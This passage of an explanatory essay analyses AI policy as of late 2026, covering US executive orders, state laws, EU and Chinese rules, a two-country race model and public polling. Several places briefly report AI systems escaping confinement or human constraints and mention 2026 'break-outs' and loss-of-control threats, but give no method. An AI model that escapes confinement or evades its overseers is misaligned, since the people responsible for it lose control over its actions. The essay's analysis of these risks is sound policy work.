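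A stricter analysis, *Threatening communication*, included only the six studies that measured people's behaviour and varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could do something about it. Threats changed behaviour only when that confidence was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Raising confidence worked only when the threat was high, with an effect of 0.71 standard deviations. The average person who received the stronger threat therefore did more than roughly 62% of the comparison group, and the average person whose confidence had been raised did more than roughly 76%. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, also concludes that telling people how to cope matters more than frightening them.

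The findings differ less than they first appear to. Fear doesn't seem to drive most people into avoidance, but fear alone may not make them act. Six studies are few, and the comparison with AI is loose, because a smoker can quit while hardly anyone can personally make superintelligence safer. Still, a warning about AI is probably more useful if it includes a specific step, such as asking a hospital to test its backups. Before 2000, US officials similarly told the public that there was work to do, that people were doing it, and that there was no need to panic. Some community groups set up food banks and encouraged people to get to know their neighbours.

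### Too mild or too alarmed

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, and they believe humanity has to succeed on the first attempt. They think moderate proposals mislead the public about the danger. Politicians who hear only requests for audits and disclosure may reasonably infer that the danger is modest.

This complaint is fair against anyone who privately expects disaster while publicly asking for a reporting rule, but not against someone who sincerely puts the risk at 5%. A halt would be a proportionate response to a 90% risk of extinction, so the dispute is mainly about the evidence. Amodei's step-by-step approach has a weakness, though, because it assumes that clear evidence will come early enough to act on. He himself moved from proposing disclosure to proposing binding tests only after a dramatic demonstration, and in June he worried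 that even the early government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

Sceptics argue that talk of the worst cases distorts policy. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they do not lead to realistic policy. But Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, also says that AI systems already hack their way out of confinement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention.

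Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Neither case involved a threat to human survival, so they are better evidence that frightened governments overreach than that the danger from superintelligence is exaggerated.

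Quiggin noticed that because a few writers predicted Y2K would end civilisation, officials with very expensive programmes could see themselves as the "sensible centre" and dismiss as extremists those who wanted to fix systems only when they failed. Binding tests for AI may likewise look moderate because other people want a worldwide halt, but legislators can't infer from this whether the tests would catch a dangerous model or what they would cost.

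## How governments weigh the risks and the benefits

Unlike Jones and Bostrom, governments rarely use calculations to compare AI's benefits and dangers. They set policy through speeches, orders and laws, which usually address one danger at a time. The table compares four governments as of early December 2026.

| Government | Benefits it stresses | Gravest risks it recognises | Binding duties on developers | Emergency powers |
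|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A lead over China, security, investment | Mainly cyberattacks | No general federal ones, but several states have laws | Export controls, used in June |
| European Union | Health, environment, industry | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Can request a model's withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| United Kingdom | Productivity | Loss of control, among others | None specific to the most capable models | Temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act |
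| China | AI in most of the economy | Loss of control, even human extinction | Security assessments for some public services | A national emergency plan that covers AI |

### President Trump's position

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they shared his concerns. The next day President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted to keep the US lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins", and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Trump thinks AI will bring "more good than bad". He also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite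 warnings from tech leaders*.

Even a smart president can't respond to AI developments he doesn't know about. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted in the June Transformer newsletter *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, points out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government learned of it.

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). An executive order made the change a week later (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Technology executives signed a separate accord with the administration (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).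 Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

If federal documents use the new name "super intelligence" for an office chatbot, a bill to prohibit superintelligence will sound like a bill to prohibit chatbots.

In early October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's first difficulty is disagreement within the government, where Cabinet factions are "fiercely divided" over AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

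By November, Trump had softened a little. His party had just lost both the House and the Senate (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). In a *60 Minutes* interview, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also thought the risks were much less real than people claim and dismissed the idea of AI destroying the world as a hoax, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать*, 2026).

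Trump is in effect making an expected-value argument that the gain from being first is large and the risk is small and manageable. He has given no probability for the risk, and the gain he usually mentions is the lead itself, not cures or higher incomes. Given METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence, he is far more confident than any measurement justifies, though if the risk were negligible, restraint would give up benefits with almost no improvement in safety.

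### The voluntary order of June 2026

The main federal measure is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June. PBS reports that Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of the US lead. According to Transformer, Bessent and two other senior officials revived the order despite opposition from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

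The order sets up a process with four parts:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
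4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Some press accounts wrongly described the 30 days as a period before public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days or none. Tech Policy Press reports that officials had compared an earlier plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

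The order is a sensible security measure. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, which would be useful against ordinary criminals too. But it leaves out a great deal as a response to catastrophic risk. The tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control, and the access period is tied to a model's release, although a model could escape earlier, while only its developer is using it.

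The government finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still secret in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. That description is plausible even though the scheme is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's best models, and other developers may have concluded that it was unwise to refuse a government request.

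### State laws and a federal bill

Several states have imposed binding duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

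New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, about what OpenAI takes in every 13 minutes. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

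These laws give officials evidence they would otherwise lack and do little to delay new treatments. They do not generally let a state stop a dangerous model. The Illinois audits, for example, check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having auditors also judge whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risks. Transformer reports that the final version might require companies to do what the auditors found necessary. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The administration is already opposing some state rules in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

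Strong federal audits would probably justify overriding state laws, since a model built in one state can cause harm in all of them. But Congress might weaken the audits during negotiations and keep the override. In June the bill had little support from House leaders of either party.

### The European Union and Britain

The introductory text of the EU's AI Act (2024) mentions benefits for health care, farming and the environment, among others, and risks that include weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of control. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets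 deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% is about $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times New York's maximum for a first violation. The Commission can also request that developers restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine those that refuse. According to Transformer, it has appointed a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

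On paper, this is the strongest of the four systems. Its main gap is that its duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, so they might never cover a model that an American company used only in its own laboratory. California does better here because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Britain relies mostly on existing regulators and on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' cooperation. When the government launched its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, it said that productivity gains from AI could average up to £47 billion a year over a decade. The government also recognises loss of control as a risk, as Jarvis told Parliament, but it has published no comparable estimate of that risk.

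### China

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

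An essay has no legal force, and this one may also be meant for foreign readers. China's leaders want AI's benefits at least as much as others do. Their "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

China restricts some AI services, contrary to Trump's claim to CBS that it had no restrictions of the kind he feared for the United States. Under Chinese rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the rules exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so Trump's claim is closer to the truth for work on superintelligence, where restrictions would matter most.

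Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China's government does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Individual companies may be. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach it, with over $53 billion of investment. If Rendall and colleagues are right, American politicians who cite China as the reason to hurry could help start the race they fear.

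### What a rival does to the calculation

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Sacks instead told the company leaders who wanted to slow down to "go ahead" without waiting for anyone's permission. But a company or country that slows down alone may lose the benefits of leading and still face the danger from whoever continues.

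*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models this problem with two countries, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries equally if the winner raced, and no chance of one if the winner paused. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from the catastrophe on the same scale.

Suppose that the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18%, but the total risk falls only to about 12%, because the other country will probably win anyway. The right choice then depends on C:

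- **C below 1.6:** each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.
- **C between 1.6 and 8.9:** each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- **C above 8.9:** each does better by pausing, even if the other races.

In the middle range, both countries could keep to a moratorium out of self-interest if each trusted the other. Racing is therefore not always the rational choice, despite the common claim that it is. A government would pause alone if it considered human extinction at least nine times as bad as victory was good.

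The exact thresholds are much less reliable because they depend on the assumption that the speed a country gains by racing is proportional to the safety it gives up. Under that assumption, if the risk were 5% instead of 15%, racing would give only a third of the advantage, and the thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2. In reality, a country that stops work loses ground however small the danger is. If racing at a 5% risk gave the same advantage as at 15%, the thresholds would be 6.8 and 32, and a moratorium would be far harder to sustain.

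A large lead changes the result in another way, because the leader has room to pause but the follower may see a pause as its only chance to overtake. In the model, a pause is also perfectly safe and delay does no harm, which leaves out patients who die waiting for a cure. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. That doesn't affect the algebra, but they may have been more willing than others to accept those assumptions.

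### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way for a country to restrain a rival without trusting it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to dominance through AI should expect other states to sabotage its projects, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think it describes the current situation fairly well, and they want governments to make it more stable.

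In the race model, sabotage reduces what a country gains from racing. If sabotage halved the speed advantage, the thresholds in the main case would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If it removed the advantage entirely, neither country would have a reason to race.

Deterrence works only if each side can tell what the other is doing, and Rendall and colleagues explain why they may not be able to. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of those capabilities are imprecise, so a government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Fear of falling behind, even if unjustified, could also make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. A deterrent that prevented a loss of control by risking nuclear war might not lower the total danger.

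Sabotage would also take away benefits that people already have. The data centres that train the next AI model may run the current one for hospitals and laboratories, so an attack could harm patients as well as slow the AI race.

A better reason for restraint may be that winning is worth less than governments assume. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, in which case a country that lost the race would remain secure. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds in the model would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Persuading leaders that their country could survive losing the race could therefore help bring about a mutual pause as much as halving the advantage of speed would.

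### What the public wants

Polls show that Americans are worried, but the results depend on the question asked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports the first three polls below. The fourth is from the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

| Poll | What it asked US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned they were that AI might cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
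| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |
| Pew, 2025 | To rate AI's risks and its benefits for society | 57% rated the risks high, 25% the benefits |

About 60% supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The 64% from the institute's later question is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people would say that companies should build something before it is safe, and the question did not mention any downside of waiting. A pollster who asked whether people would accept a ten-year delay to a cancer cure, or a Chinese lead in AI, might get a very different answer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirming the 64%, but someone can believe that AI poses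 risks and still want companies to build it.

Pew's question is the most useful because it covered both risks and benefits, but a person who rates the risks high may be thinking of lost jobs or false information rather than extinction. All four polls came before the break-outs of 2026, so they may understate present concern. In a 2026 comparison of 15 large economies, reported by Transformer, Americans were the least supportive of building AI data centres, at 26%, although their government stresses the AI race more than most.

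### No published comparison

None of these governments appears to have published an explicit comparison of the possible benefits and harms of superintelligence. Several have published estimates of AI's benefits. Besides Britain's £47 billion, Canada's 2026 strategy projects 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a 3% boost to GDP. None of these figures is about superintelligence, and neither government has compared them with a probability of catastrophe.

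Officials already estimate the probability of other dangers. Britain's *National Risk Register* (2023) put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5–25%, but it placed AI among long-term risks that it did not score. For AI, a government could at least publish a probability range and explain how large a reduction in risk would justify a year's delay. Voters could then see which assumption they disagreed with, though this is hard when the tests used to decide which models are dangerous are classified.

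Since 1993, an executive order has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations. Agencies need not do a similar analysis when the government decides not to regulate a technology, although that decision may expose people to much greater harm.

### What distorts the choice

Elections reward politicians for benefits that voters notice before the next vote. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that a party's efforts to stay in power can conflict with the country's long-term interest. In June, House Democrats were reluctant to support the bipartisan AI bill because it would give Republicans a success before the midterms. According to RIA Novosti, Trump and his officials described the warnings about AI as a Democratic attempt to influence the midterms. But the usual complaint about short terms of office applies less to AI than to climate change, because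 today's politicians could still be in office when superintelligence arrives if it is only a few years away.

Money also influences how governments choose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has donated to Leading the Future, a political spending group that favours rapid development. Anthropic supports a network that includes Public First, a group that favours more safety rules. Both groups planned to back the same candidate in an Oklahoma race, so their spending doesn't always give voters a choice between the two views. OpenAI says it does not direct Leading the Future. OpenAI's own policy proposal would make government testing mandatory but would not let the testers block a model.

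Senior officials have reportedly discussed having the government buy shares in the largest AI companies, and Transformer reports that ten members of the administration may have held up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock. Public ownership could spread the gains from AI more widely, which would strengthen the case for pursuing them. But officials deciding whether to pause AI development would then know that any pause would cost the treasury money.

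The last distortion is that people notice some deaths more than others. When a regulator approves a drug that kills patients, their families know whom to blame, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because a regulator delayed a drug that would have saved them. Drug regulators have therefore learned to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one, which is partly why trials are slow.

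Nobody can name the people who will die because a cure from superintelligence came ten years late, or the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. Officials are therefore likely to respond to what they can see, such as share prices, China's latest model, a hacked company or a protest against a data centre. A visible accident with AI might lead to strict rules for that one kind of accident without drawing much more attention to delayed cures or the risk of catastrophe.
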